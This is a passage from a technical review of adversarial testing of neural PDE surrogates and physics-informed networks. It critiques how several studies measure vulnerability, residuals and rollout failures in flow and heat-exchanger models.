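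The bracket is the magnitude, and ρ(k) is the share of it that changing k entries can reach. Roy and colleagues prove that ρ(1) is at least 1/√d_eff. In the five-input example, ρ(1) is 4/√20, or 0.89, while the bound gives only 0.56. Computing d_eff requires the individual sensitivities, which are enough to compute ρ(k) directly, and ρ(k) is more informative than the bound.

They measured the Jacobians on 50 test inputs. The last column of the table follows from the other two, because the definition of d_eff gives ‖s‖ = 102 · (mean column norm) / √d_eff.

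| Surrogate | d_eff | Mean column norm | Implied ‖s‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.02 | 0.0003 | 0.030 |
| S-DeepONet | 4.35 | 0.0008 | 0.039 |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 0.0022 | 0.040 |
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 0.0023 | 0.042 |

According to Roy and colleagues, S-DeepONet is the most vulnerable because its sensitivity is moderate in magnitude and concentrated in a few inputs. MIMONet and NOMAD have high sensitivity, but it is spread over about a third of the inputs, so an attacker has to change many of them. POD-DeepONet's sensitivity is extremely concentrated but low in magnitude.

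The paper's account of POD-DeepONet confuses two measures of magnitude. Its formula uses ‖s‖, but its comparison of theory and experiment uses the mean column norm instead. POD-DeepONet responds to only one of the 102 entries, and that entry's sensitivity is about 100 times the mean, so averaging hides it. Measured by ‖s‖, the four magnitudes differ by a factor of at most 1.4. The formula then predicts that changing a single entry can move POD-DeepONet's output about as far as changing any number of entries, which matches its flat success rates.

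The corrected formula doesn't explain S-DeepONet, because S-DeepONet's magnitude is no higher than NOMAD's and only 1.3 times POD-DeepONet's. One possible reason is that the columns aren't all orthogonal. Three equal responses add up to three times a single response if they point the same way, but only √3 times if they are orthogonal. Roy and colleagues report an average cosine similarity below 0.05 between columns, but an average over thousands of pairs could be that low even if a few neighbouring heat-flux entries had nearly identical effects.

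They also report that the measured order of vulnerability matches the predicted one, with POD-DeepONet last. But with three changed entries, the search's success rate against POD-DeepONet is 25.2%, higher than against MIMONet or NOMAD. POD-DeepONet comes last only in average prediction change, which they give as 12%. That figure can't be right. The search changed the prediction by more than 20% on 73.6% of the inputs and by more than 10% on the rest, so the average must be at least 17%.

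### Does a low-rank output limit the damage?

POD-DeepONet can only predict combinations of its 32 fixed shapes per field. Roy and colleagues argue that this low-rank output puts a ceiling on the error and recommend similar constraints as a defence. For small perturbations of up to k entries, their supporting bound is

relative prediction change ≤ ε σ √k / ‖c(a)‖

where c(a) lists the predicted coefficients of these shapes and σ is the largest factor by which the coefficient network amplifies an input change. The number of shapes doesn't appear in the bound. Even a surrogate with a single shape can double its prediction by doubling one coefficient. Fixed shapes do rule out some kinds of wrong prediction, such as fine-grained noise, but they don't limit its size.

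POD-DeepONet's success rates plateau because the network ignores the heat flux. Its heat-flux columns have norms of about 10⁻¹², so once the search has changed the velocity or the temperature, changing the remaining entries does not help. The fixed shapes are not an obvious cause, and the branch networks have the same layout as those in NOMAD, which does respond to heat flux.

### Two different quantities in the headline

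The 1.5% in the headline is the surrogate's error against the solver, whereas the 37% to 63% is the change in its prediction when the input is perturbed, which is measured without the solver. A perfect surrogate would have 0% error, yet its prediction could still change by 30%, so the two figures don't show an increase in error. Neither the main results nor the appendices include a solver run on a perturbed input, though ten such runs would have taken at most 15 hours.

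For MIMONet, NOMAD and POD-DeepONet, the one-entry results probably mostly reflect correct physics. Every successful one-entry change to their inputs set either the inlet velocity to between 4.25 and 4.77 m/s or the inlet temperature to between 275 and 309 K, well within the training range. The perturbed input was therefore another ordinary operating condition, and these surrogates have an average error of about 1.5% on such conditions.

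The size of the changes partly supports this reading. Raising the inlet velocity by 18%, from 4.05 to 4.77 m/s, should speed up the flow inside the channel by a similar proportion. Among the one-entry changes above the 30% threshold, two of the three velocity components changed by 13% to 17% on average. The third changed by 35% to 47%, which this scaling doesn't explain, and the pressure changed by 61% to 73%.

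Roy and colleagues probably computed the percentage changes in pressure on rescaled outputs. Pressures in the training data range from 98,450 to 102,380 Pa, so a 60% change in the pressure itself would be about 15 times the entire range. If the outputs were rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, with zero at the middle of the range, a pressure 393 Pa above the middle would become 0.2. A shift of 236 Pa would then change the rescaled value by 60% but the pressure by only 0.2%. Roy and colleagues say they computed the test errors on unscaled predictions. If they did compute the changes on rescaled outputs, the headline figures differ in scale as well as in definition.

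The prediction change is more meaningful in the scenario that motivated the study, where someone falsifies a sensor reading. The equipment is still in its original state, so the right answer is G(a) and the relevant measure is the fixed-reference error, which is close to the prediction change. A surrogate that starts 1.5% from the solver and then moves by 43% ends up between 41% and 45% from G(a), and would badly mislead an operator who relied on it. But the solver would also give a wrong answer if it received the same false velocity. The result shows the danger of trusting false data. Showing that neural surrogates add to that danger would require the re-solved error.

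### Spikes outside the training data

Roy and colleagues state that all perturbed inputs stay inside the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of training inputs, because each new value lies within one standard deviation of the mean. This limits each entry separately, but the hull also depends on how the entries vary together. The training heat-flux profiles are all scaled copies of one sine curve, so any weighted average of them is too. For example, averaging sines with peaks 18 and 22 gives a sine with peak 20. If the search changes only one of the 100 heat-flux values, the profile is no longer a scaled copy of that curve and lies outside the hull. The claim can therefore hold only for perturbations that leave the heat flux unchanged.

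The permitted values make the problem worse near the ends of the wall. Roy and colleagues use one mean and one standard deviation for all 100 heat-flux entries, so a changed entry must take a value between 6.3 and 18.9 kW/m² wherever it is. The sinusoidal heat flux is zero at the last point and about 0.6 kW/m² at the point before it, so any change to the last value creates a jump of at least 5.7 kW/m² between the two. In standardized units, the last value starts at −2 and must move by one to three standard deviations.

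With a peak of 20 kW/m², about a fifth of the points start below the permitted range and another fifth, in the middle of the wall, start above it. The search can change these points only by moving them into the permitted range, which takes at most 1.1 kW/m² in the middle of the wall but up to 6.3 kW/m² near the ends. The successful three-entry perturbations of S-DeepONet cluster at the last three positions, where any change requires a jump into the permitted range.

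Such inputs would also be easier to detect than Roy and colleagues suggest. They argue that the inputs would pass a check on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a combination of values is, given the correlations between them. To estimate this distance, they add up squared standardized values as if the 100 heat-flux entries varied independently, but in the training data these entries are perfectly correlated. A monitoring system could fit a single sine curve to the readings and flag any value that doesn't match.

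A check on the outputs gives similar results. Roy and colleagues tested whether the changed predictions stayed within three standard deviations of normal ones. All the predictions from successful one-entry changes passed, as expected if most of them are good predictions for another operating condition. With three changed entries, 28% passed on POD-DeepONet, 9% on MIMONet, and none on NOMAD or S-DeepONet. The check therefore detected the large changes to S-DeepONet's predictions, although the study describes it as unable to detect such changes.

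A spike can still be a fair test, because real sensors fail and the heat flux on a real wall need not follow a sine. But it tests the surrogate on an input unlike any in its training data, and the average test error contains no information about such inputs. For example, in this data set, two points equally far from opposite ends of the wall always have equal heat fluxes, q₁ and q₂. A surrogate could wrongly add 5(q₁ − q₂) to its output without changing its result on any training or test input. But if q₁ alone rises by 1, this term adds 5 to the output.

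### The impossibility theorem

Roy and colleagues also present a theorem from which they conclude that accurate surrogates are inherently vulnerable. It assumes that, near the input a, the surrogate's output is within η of the solver's and its Jacobian is within Lη of the solver's, for some constant L. Let s_max be the largest column norm of the solver's Jacobian. Then there is a change of at most ε to a single entry for which

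‖F(a + δ) − F(a)‖ ≥ ε s_max − εLη − O(ε²)

where O(ε²) stands for terms that become negligible when ε is small. As the surrogate improves, η goes to zero and the right side approaches ε s_max. The vulnerability therefore doesn't disappear with better accuracy.

The inequality is correct, but its left side measures a change in the prediction. An accurate surrogate must respond to any input that changes the true solution, so even the exact solver, for which η is zero, is "vulnerable" in this sense. A similar inequality holds for the fixed-reference error, because F(a) is within η of G(a).

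For the re-solved error, the theorem's own assumption leads to the opposite conclusion. If the surrogate is within η of the solver everywhere near a, then it is also within η at a + δ:

‖F(a + δ) − G(a + δ)‖ ≤ η

The re-solved error, which compares the surrogate with the solver at the changed input, goes to zero as the surrogate improves. For example, if the solver is G(a) = 3a and the surrogate is F(a) = 3a + 0.01, raising a by 1 changes the prediction by 3, but the re-solved error is still 0.01.

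The choice of objective affects which defences make sense. Roy and colleagues list reduced accuracy as one of four ways out of the trade-off, along with tighter input limits, output projection and less concentrated sensitivity. A surrogate that hardly reacted to the inlet velocity would look very robust by their measure and would simply be wrong. (The same group's later defence belongs to the section on retraining.)

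The theorem also doesn't describe these networks well. Its assumption about the Jacobian is reasonable for smooth networks, but the four surrogates use ReLU units, which have a kink at zero. More seriously, the theorem assumes accuracy near *a* in every direction, which a low average error doesn't establish. The simulations never changed one heat-flux value alone, so the networks' responses to such changes can be far from the solver's even when their test errors are tiny.

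### Where the surrogates contradict each other

S-DeepONet's response to the heat flux is still hard to explain as correct physics. Across all thresholds, 51% of its successful three-entry perturbations changed only heat-flux values, and these moved the prediction by 43% on average. Changing three of the 100 values alters the total heat from the wall by at most about 5%. Between simulations, the total varies by up to 10% in either direction, and POD-DeepONet's predictions do not respond to this variation at all, yet its test error is only 1.52%. Heat flux therefore seems to have little effect on the pressure and velocity in this exchanger. A local spike could in principle act differently from a uniform increase, but it would be surprising if it caused a 43% change.

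A plausible reason the last few heat-flux values have a large effect is that the GRU processes them just before it passes on its state, so later values can't dilute their effect. These values also have the largest column norms of the heat-flux entries, and the correlation between an entry's column norm and how often the search chose it was 0.99.

Comparing two surrogates gives firmer evidence and doesn't require the solver. When only the heat flux changes, POD-DeepONet's prediction should barely change. If S-DeepONet's prediction changes by 43%, and both surrogates were originally within about 1.5% of the solver, their new predictions are at least 40% apart. The solver's answer to the perturbed input must then differ from at least one of them by at least 20%. (This assumes that the test errors and the prediction changes use the same scale, which is uncertain given the pressure figures.) The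 comparison alone can't show which surrogate is wrong, but the small change in total heat suggests that it is S-DeepONet.

NOMAD shows a weaker version of the same conflict. When ten entries were changed, 13% of the successful perturbations against NOMAD altered only the heat flux, and these moved its prediction by 25% on average. By the same reasoning, either NOMAD or POD-DeepONet has an error of at least 11% on a typical input of this kind.

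A searcher could also maximize this disagreement directly, using ‖F₁(a + δ) − F₂(a + δ)‖ as the objective for two surrogates F₁ and F₂. At least one of them must then have a re-solved error of at least half the largest value found. This search would need only the fast networks, and an engineer could then run the slow solver on just the few inputs where they disagree most. It would miss any error that both surrogates share, which is a real risk when they learn from the same 1,236 simulations.

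## Physics-informed networks: searching for large residuals

A plain physics-informed neural network (PINN) takes only the coordinates of a point in space and time as input, and automatic differentiation gives the PDE residual at any such point. A search for large residuals therefore needs neither a solver nor a second network for comparison.

Searching the domain for large residuals avoids two difficulties of the earlier searches. Every point in the domain is an admissible input, so the searcher doesn't have to choose a perturbation budget. Moving to another point also leaves the physical problem unchanged, so the correct solution stays the same. However, the residual measures how badly the network violates the equation, which can differ greatly from the network's distance to the true solution.

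### Gradient ascent over coordinates

For Burgers' equation, the residual at a point (x, t) is

r = ∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x − ν ∂²u/∂x²

where u is the network's output. The search maximizes r², whose gradient is 2r∇r, so each step is

(x, t) ← project((x, t) + α · 2r∇r)

Here α is the step size, and the projection moves any point that has left the domain to the nearest point on its boundary. Because r contains a second derivative, ∇r contains third derivatives, which smooth activation functions such as tanh have. A ReLU network would not work because it is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

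As a small example, take the equation −u″ = π² sin(πx) for x between 0 and 1, with u = 0 at both ends. The exact solution is sin(πx). Suppose a network has learned 4x(1 − x) instead, which is never more than 0.056 away from it. The second derivative of 4x(1 − x) is −8, so

r = 8 − π² sin(πx)

At x = 0.2, r is 2.2 and the slope of r² is −110, so the search moves left. Fixed steps of 0.05 take it to x = 0, and r² rises from 4.8 to 64. The next step would leave the domain, so the projection returns the search to x = 0. A search that starts at x = 0.4 moves right and stops at x = 0.5, where r² is only 3.5. The search therefore needs many starting points, as it did over input fields.

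In this example, the residual is largest at the two ends, where the network's error is exactly zero. The error peaks near x = 0.15 and x = 0.85.

### Using the search to place training points

Researchers have mostly used this search to train PINNs rather than to test finished ones. A PINN learns from the residual at its collocation points, so it can violate the equation badly between them. Three closely related methods search for places where the residual is large and put training points there.

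Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, call their method AT-PINN. In its main test, it first trains a network on 500 points spread over the domain. It then shifts each point at random and applies up to 20 steps of 0.02 per coordinate in the direction of the gradient's sign, with the total movement from these steps capped at 0.1. The points with the highest residuals join the training set, the network trains again, and the cycle repeats. (The published pseudocode computes every gradient at the same point, which would turn the 20 steps into a single jump. The paper's tests with different numbers of steps suggest that the actual program does move the point.)

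The test problem was a two-dimensional Poisson equation, −Δu = f, whose solution has three sharp ridges and three sharp trenches. The largest residual fell about 1,700-fold, from over 6,000 before the first search to about 3.5 after 12 rounds. Over the same period, the relative mean squared error of the solution fell only about 17-fold, from 4.27 to 0.256. The solution was still too inaccurate for most purposes.

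The next table compares AT-PINN's solution error with the errors from four other ways of choosing points. Latin hypercube sampling spreads random points evenly. Residual-based adaptive refinement (RAR) draws extra random points and keeps those with the highest residuals. Self-adaptive importance sampling (SAIS) draws points from a normal distribution fitted to the high-residual region.

| Equation | Latin hypercube | Uniform random | RAR | SAIS | AT-PINN |
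|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, 8 rounds | 0.52 | 0.91 | 1.7 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Burgers, 2 rounds | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.064 | 0.056 |
| Allen–Cahn, 8 rounds | 0.53 | 0.033 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.018 |

AT-PINN has the lowest error in every row, but the comparison isn't very fair. On the Poisson problem, the Latin hypercube network trained for 50,000 passes over its points, while AT-PINN had trained for 600,000 by the eighth round. Results also varied from run to run, and Li, Shi and colleagues selected which runs to show. For Allen–Cahn, they show failed runs for Latin hypercube sampling and RAR but a successful one for uniform sampling, although all three methods sometimes succeeded.

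On the Allen–Cahn equation, which models how mixed materials separate, capping the movement also had the useful side effect of making the network learn early times before later ones. The first 500 points all lay at times up to 0.2, where the network can learn from the initial condition. Each round could move points forward by up to 0.2, so after four rounds they covered the whole interval up to t = 1.

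A later journal article from the same university, *PINNs failure region localization and refinement through white-box adversarial attack* (Shi and colleagues, 2025), takes the same approach. It uses a white-box attack to find where a PINN fails, especially for solutions with several length scales or sharp features, and samples training points there.

The third method, from *RAMS* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), raises the squared residual by gradient ascent with Adam, an optimizer that rescales its steps. The evidence for this method is stronger because the paper tests six existing ways to choose collocation points, each with and without the search, and averages the error over ten runs.

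On Burgers' equation with uniform random points, the search reduced the relative error from 18.1% to 1.0%. At each of 75 stages, it moved only 50 of the network's 5,000 collocation points, by ten steps each. The 18.1% baseline is far above Raissi and colleagues' best error on the same problem, but their results with fewer points were erratic, so it isn't implausible. The improvement averaged more than 50% on a wave equation and ranged from about 40% to 95% on a Poisson problem with one narrow peak.

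The search matters most in high dimensions. Ouyang and colleagues also solved a Poisson problem on the cube from −1 to 1 in d dimensions, with the exact solution exp(−10‖x‖²), a single bump at the centre. Of 20,000 uniform random points, about 3,900 lie within 0.5 of the centre when d = 2, but the expected number is only 0.05 when d = 10. A network trained on the ten-dimensional points can return zero everywhere and still satisfy the equation almost perfectly at every one. Random sampling failed in seven or more dimensions, with a relative mean squared error near 1. With the search, the error stayed below 0.01 even in ten dimensions.

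RAMS can also adjust the input functions of a neural operator to raise the operator's residual. After each step, it smooths the functions with the kernel that generated the training inputs, because they developed irregular fluctuations without smoothing. For a DeepONet trained on solver data for a wave equation, choosing inputs this way instead of at random reduced the error by 23% with 50 training examples and by 63% with 200.

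These results measure how much the search helps training, not how well it finds the worst residual. In one AT-PINN test, steps of 0.04 located the peaks better than steps of 0.02, but Li, Shi and colleagues preferred the shorter steps because they wanted training points across the whole failing region. When they let points move by up to 0.4, training could fail altogether. In one RAMS test, 300 search steps gave a more accurate network than 400.

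Sampling methods that favour high residuals often neglect points with medium or low ones, and *Mitigating Instability in High Residual Adaptive Sampling for PINNs via Langevin Dynamics* (Jeong, Seo and Hwang, 2025) shows that these methods need stricter limits on the learning rate to keep training stable. Someone who only wants to test a network isn't training it, so they should search for high residuals as hard as possible.

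### How a small residual can hide a large error

The Allen–Cahn equation used to test AT-PINN is

∂u/∂t = 0.0001 ∂²u/∂x² + 5(u − u³)

Setting u to zero satisfies the Allen–Cahn equation exactly, and ordinary PINNs tend to drift towards this wrong solution at later times. Dropping the small diffusion term simplifies the equation to du/dt = 5(u − u³). Suppose u starts at 0.001 and a network returns 0.001 at all times. Its output matches the initial condition exactly, and the residual is −0.005 everywhere. But the true solution grows to 0.999 by t = 2. The error is about 200 times the largest residual, and no search for large residuals could reveal it.

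Whether a small residual guarantees a small error depends on the stability of the equation. In this context, stability means that

‖û − u‖ ≤ C · (‖r‖ + ‖m‖)

where û is the network's output, u the true solution, r the residual, and m the mismatch in the initial and boundary data. The constant C depends on the equation and the domain but not on the network. For −u″ = f on the interval from 0 to 1 with exact boundary values, the largest error is at most one eighth of the largest residual. The residual of 8 in the earlier example therefore guarantees an error of at most 1, and the actual error was 0.056.

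In the growth example, small differences can grow like e⁵ᵗ, and the corresponding constant is (e⁵ᵗ − 1)/5, or about 4,400 at t = 2. A residual of 0.005 then guarantees only that the error is below about 22. An equation can be formally stable and still have a constant too large for the error bound to be useful.

The choice of norm also affects how much narrow peaks in the residual count. PINN training usually minimizes the mean square of the residual r. If r is 1 on a millionth of the domain and zero elsewhere, its root mean square is only 0.001. Averaging |r|ᵖ with a larger exponent p gives such peaks more weight, and as p goes to infinity, only the maximum counts.

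For some equations, an accurate solution depends on keeping the peaks of the residual small. *Is L^2 Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?* (2022) studies a class of Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations, which describe the best achievable result in a control problem. It proves that these equations are stable only if the residual is measured in an L^p norm with large enough p. According to the review *Numerical analysis of physics-informed neural networks and related models* (2024), the required p grows roughly with the number of dimensions, and a network trained on the mean squared residual may be arbitrarily far from the true solution. The 2022 paper therefore minimizes the maximum residual, using an algorithm similar to adversarial training. Its stability result is probably the best theoretical argument for searching for large residuals, although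 it covers only this class of equations.

Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), in *Certified machine learning*, derive a rigorous upper bound on a PINN's prediction error for ordinary differential equations. For PDEs, *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a small residual at finitely many sample points guarantees nothing about the predicted field without further assumptions, including stability.

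### Lower bounds from search and certified upper bounds

A residual search, like the searches over input fields, gives only a lower bound on the maximum. An upper bound requires a proof that covers every point in the domain.

*Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) computes certified bounds on the residual with a method called ∂-CROWN. The method encloses each nonlinear function in the network between two straight lines and carries these limits through the layers to bound the output and its derivatives. Combining these bounds gives an upper bound on the squared residual, r², at every point in a box. This bound is usually loose at first, so the method repeatedly splits the box with the largest gap between its certified bound and the sampled values of r².

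A simpler calculation shows why splitting helps. Suppose we want an upper bound on x − x² for x between 0 and 1, where the true maximum is 0.25. Here x is at most 1 and x² is at least 0, so the expression is at most 1. If we do the same on ten equal intervals and take the largest result, the bound falls to 0.35.

Eiras and colleagues applied ∂-CROWN to four PINNs from earlier work, each with one space coordinate and time as inputs. They used the largest squared residual found at random points as the lower bound.

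| Equation | Largest r² at 10,000 points | Largest r² at 1,000,000 points | Certified upper bound on r² | Computing time for the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 0.103 | 3.2 days |
| Schrödinger | 0.00073 | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 7.8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

For Burgers' equation, the true maximum of r² lies between 0.018 and 0.103, bounds that differ by a factor of 5.7. For Allen–Cahn and diffusion–sorption (a model of pollutants in groundwater), the two bounds differ by about 1%, so the largest r² among the million random points was already very close to the true maximum.

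The diffusion–sorption network also shows that a small sample can miss the largest residuals. The largest squared residual found rose from 0.0011 with 10,000 points to 21.09 with a million, so the high-residual region must be tiny. If it covers one part in 100,000 of the domain, 10,000 random points miss it about 90% of the time. Gradient ascent might find it from fewer points if the residual rises gradually towards it, but not if the residual is flat outside a narrow spike, because the gradient there would give no direction to follow. Eiras and colleagues didn't try gradient ascent, which might also have raised the lower bound for Burgers.

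The certificates take days on a laptop because the bounds tighten slowly. After 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, the bound for Burgers was still 13, while two older bounding methods were at 178 and 2,780. Higher dimensions would slow the process further, since halving a box along every coordinate produces four boxes with two inputs and 1,024 with ten. A certificate of this kind is therefore probably impractical for the ten-dimensional problem that RAMS solved, although a search is practical there.

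Certifying a bound on the residual does not by itself certify the solution's accuracy, as Eiras and colleagues acknowledge. The Allen–Cahn network has a squared residual of up to 10.8 but a mean solution error of 0.0079. For Burgers' equation, they compared networks saved at different stages of training and found that those with larger maximum residuals also tended to have larger maximum errors against a numerical solver. The residual is therefore useful for comparing networks on one equation, but not across equations.

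### Moving points on an airfoil

One experiment tests a finished physics-informed network, but it measures the difference from a solver's solution instead of the residual. In *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) attacked NNfoil-C, a network that predicts frictionless flow around airfoils. Its 16 inputs are two spatial coordinates, the Mach number, the angle of attack and 12 shape parameters, so a single network covers a range of airfoils and flow conditions.

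The attack changed only the coordinates of 200 points on the airfoil's surface, not the shape or flow parameters. It moved each coordinate by 3% of its value, either in the direction that raises the network's loss or in a random direction. Zhang and colleagues compared the predicted surface pressure with a reference from a conventional finite-volume solver for six combinations of shape and flow. The relative error was generally below 10% with random moves, but almost always above 10% with moves chosen to raise the loss, reaching 20% in some cases.

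The solver didn't have to run again because the airfoil and the flow were the same as before. But pressure varies along the surface, so the correct value at a moved point differs from the value at the original point. Zhang and colleagues don't describe reading the reference pressure at the new positions. In the same paper, they attacked a network that predicts the energy of methane molecules. There they recomputed the reference for the moved atoms and called this step crucial. The airfoil figures therefore seem to be fixed-reference errors, which include some correct change in pressure.

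Moving a point could change the correct value substantially. If the pressure coefficient (a scaled pressure) rises from −1.0 to −0.8 over a tenth of the airfoil's length, moving a point by 3% of the length changes the correct value by 0.06, or about 6%. Changing x and y separately can also push a point off the surface, either into the surrounding air or into the solid, where there is no flow to predict.

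The comparison with random moves controls for part of this. Suppose the network were exact, and moving a point in x changed the pressure by A while moving it in y changed it by B. The worst combination of directions would change the pressure by |A| + |B|, and random directions would change it by √(A² + B²) on average (as a root mean square). For small moves, correct pressure changes alone could therefore make the gradient attack look at most √2 (about 1.4) times as damaging as random moves. A larger ratio would point to a defect in the network, such as steep ripples between its training points. The reported ranges allow a ratio of two or more, but they are too broad to show whether it exceeds √2.

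*Scientific AI systems require domain-aware robustness validation* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), published in a journal in July 2026, is almost certainly the same study under a new title, because it has the same 17 authors and covers the same five fields of application. The 2024 version describes the vulnerability as an inherent property of AI systems, whereas the published abstract says that failure patterns vary between fields and seem to be specific to each. For the airfoils, interpolating the existing finite-volume solution at the moved points would show how much of the 10% to 20% is prediction error, with almost no extra computation.

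## Surrogates that step forward in time: turbulence and weather

The airfoil network gives its answer in a single evaluation. Many surrogates of time-dependent flows instead predict one short step ahead, and users make longer forecasts by feeding each prediction back in as the next input, a process called a rollout. An adversary who perturbs the initial condition directly changes only the first input, but the change affects every later step. If the flow is chaotic, the perturbation also moves the true solution far from its original course, so a large difference between the perturbed and unperturbed rollouts at late times need not be a surrogate error.

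### How a perturbation travels through a rollout

In this section, F and G stand for a single step of the surrogate and the solver, and Fⁿ and Gⁿ for n steps. Let uₙ = Gⁿ(a) be the true state after n steps and ûₙ = Fⁿ(a) the predicted one. The error one step later is

ûₙ₊₁ − uₙ₊₁ = [F(ûₙ) − G(ûₙ)] + [G(ûₙ) − G(uₙ)]

The bracket that contains F is the new error the surrogate makes in this step. The other bracket is the existing error after the true dynamics have acted on it. Diffusion shrinks this error and chaos enlarges it. The new errors also tend to grow during a rollout, because ûₙ drifts away from the states in the training data.

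Dai, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on the Attractor*, measured how fast chaos enlarges a difference in three-dimensional turbulence. Their flow fills a periodic box, with random forcing that stirs it at the largest scales. The solver works on a 128 × 128 × 128 grid, fine enough to resolve the smallest eddies. One surrogate step covers a twentieth of a turnover time, which is roughly how long a large eddy takes to turn over once. When they ran the solver from two initial states 0.1% apart, the difference grew by a factor of e every 1.15 turnover times, or 23 steps:

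difference after n steps ≈ 0.1% · e^(n/23)

This gives a relative difference of 0.27% after 23 steps, 5.5% after 92 and 44% after 140. Two fields of equal norm with a relative difference of d have a correlation of 1 − d²/2, so 44% corresponds to 0.90. This agrees with the measured correlation, which stayed above 0.9 for seven turnover times, or 140 steps. After that the growth levels off, because two unrelated fields of equal norm differ by only about 141%.

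This calculation uses no surrogate. A perfect surrogate's prediction would also change by 44% at step 140, and an attacker could present that change as a 440-fold amplification of a tiny perturbation.

Re-solving, which compares Fⁿ(a + δ) with Gⁿ(a + δ), removes this effect because both runs start from the same perturbed state. But the surrogate's errors also grow at the chaotic rate. A surrogate that is off by 0.1% in its first step and exact in all the others would still be about 44% off 140 steps later. An adversary can exploit this by pushing the flow into a more sensitive state, where the surrogate's ordinary errors grow faster. The final re-solved error would then be large even though no single step was unusually inaccurate.

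Chaos amplifies errors less over a short horizon, and in ten steps it enlarges a difference in this flow by a factor of only 1.5. Sun ran the surrogate and the solver from the same perturbed field but compared them only at one late time, t = 19, which doesn't show how much of the final error came from amplification. A searcher can separate the two by restarting the solver from each predicted state and measuring the one-step error, F(ûₙ) − G(ûₙ). This takes one solver step per surrogate step, as much solver work as an ordinary re-solve.

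A short horizon also makes the gradient more useful. After 300 steps at the rate above, a small difference would grow by a factor of about 460,000, so the gradient of the final error describes the effect only of perturbations smaller than about two millionths of the flow. Dai and colleagues found that with differences of 5%, growth stopped being exponential within the first turnover time. A gradient search that allows perturbations of 5% therefore can't rely on derivatives taken through hundreds of steps.

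Over longer horizons, a tester can compare statistics of the flow, such as its mean energy, the distribution of energy over large and small scales, and its enstrophy (the mean squared vorticity, which gives small eddies more weight). A steadily stirred flow should settle into the same long-run statistics from almost any starting state, so the solver can compute the reference statistics once for all perturbed inputs. If a perturbation permanently changes the surrogate's statistics, the surrogate is wrong. This test doesn't work for a five-day weather forecast, which still depends on its initial state.

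A surrogate that returned random snapshots from an archive of real turbulence would score perfectly on statistics but forecast poorly. Still, *Uncertainty quantification and stability of neural operators for prediction of three-dimensional turbulence* (2025) considers consistent long-term statistics more critical than short-term pointwise precision for this kind of flow. Pointwise tests over a few steps can also mislead. In *TurtLES* (2026), a benchmark of turbulent wakes behind cylinders, several surrogates were reasonably accurate at first but differed substantially in stability over long rollouts.

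### Blow-up and freezing

Turbulence surrogates can fail without an adversary. Dai and colleagues trained five architectures on the same simulations and started rollouts from three unperturbed test states. The table gives each network's median over the three states, from a single training run. The U-Net is a convolutional network that processes the field at several resolutions. The TFNO is a variant of the FNO with compressed weights. DPOT and FactFormer use the attention mechanism common in language models.

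| Surrogate | Error after one step | Energy leaves its normal range | First failure of either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 4.9% | step 13 | step 13 |
| FNO | 10.2% | step 408 | step 17 |
| TFNO | 12.8% | step 33 | step 19 |
| DPOT | 16.4% | step 11 | step 11 |
| FactFormer | 11.9% | step 6 | step 6 |

The U-Net blows up within a few dozen steps. In one rollout, its kinetic energy was within 1% of the starting value at step 5 and 33 times that value by step 20. Dai and colleagues count a blow-up once the energy exceeds e² (about 7.4) times its initial value. This limit is lenient, because the real flow's energy fluctuates with a standard deviation of only 12%. Two more U-Nets trained with other random seeds blew up at steps 21 and 22, so the median blow-up time for the three networks is 21 steps, or about one turnover time.

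The FNO freezes, meaning that its output stops changing while the energy still looks normal. It counts as frozen when its output changes by less than 3% per step for three steps in a row, whereas the real flow changes by 10% to 25% per step. The FNO froze at step 17, but anyone monitoring only the energy would have thought it stable for another 391 steps. Dai and colleagues suggest that its Fourier layers, which keep only low frequencies, bias it towards a smooth field that no longer passes energy between scales. A frozen surrogate would look robust if judged by its prediction change, because it passes a perturbation on without amplifying it as the true flow would.

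Some rollouts go wrong even though they keep moving and their energy stays normal. In one such rollout, a retrained U-Net reached twenty times the correct enstrophy, and neither test for failure would have detected the error.

Dai and colleagues argue that chaos can't explain the U-Net's blow-up, because a 5% discrepancy would grow to only about 14% in 23 steps. They consider only a single discrepancy, but the surrogate adds a new error at every step. If each new error is 4.9% and grows at the chaotic rate, the total after 15 steps is about 27% when the errors point in unrelated directions and about 100% when they all point the same way. The U-Net's measured error at step 15 was 350%, so their conclusion holds, but by a smaller margin than they suggest.

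(An error of 4.9% per step is also larger than it sounds. In one step that they measured, the flow itself changed by 13.7%, so the U-Net gets roughly a third of the change wrong.)

The remaining growth comes from the network. Dai and colleagues added small perturbations to a state and measured the factor by which one step of the solver or the U-Net enlarged them:

| Perturbation | Solver | U-Net |
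|---|---|---|
| Random noise, mostly at small scales | 0.417 | 1.04 |
| The surrogate's own typical error | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| Worst direction found for each | 1.036 | 2.86 |

In the real flow, viscosity removes more than half of the random noise in one step, while the U-Net keeps all of it. The U-Net nearly triples a perturbation in its worst direction. A perturbation 0.1% the size of the flow would become larger than the flow in seven steps if it kept pointing in that direction.

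Across seven networks trained in different ways, those with larger worst-direction factors generally failed earlier in a rollout (a rank correlation of −0.93), whereas the one-step error predicted the time of failure poorly. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that seven networks are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that a search over single steps can find weaknesses that matter in long rollouts.

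### Searching with the network alone

As early as 2022, *Adversarial Noise Injection for Learned Turbulence Simulations* proposed training turbulence surrogates on worst-case perturbations instead of Gaussian noise. *Adversarial vulnerability of machine-learning surrogates for computational fluid dynamics* (2026), by Chen, Cao and Zhang, audited FNO and U-Net surrogates on three two-dimensional flows and, as Dai and colleagues report, found them fragile. It also judges conventional adversarial training impractical because a perturbed input has a new solution, so each valid training label requires a new simulation. Measuring re-solved error also requires new simulations, which are harder to run in three dimensions.

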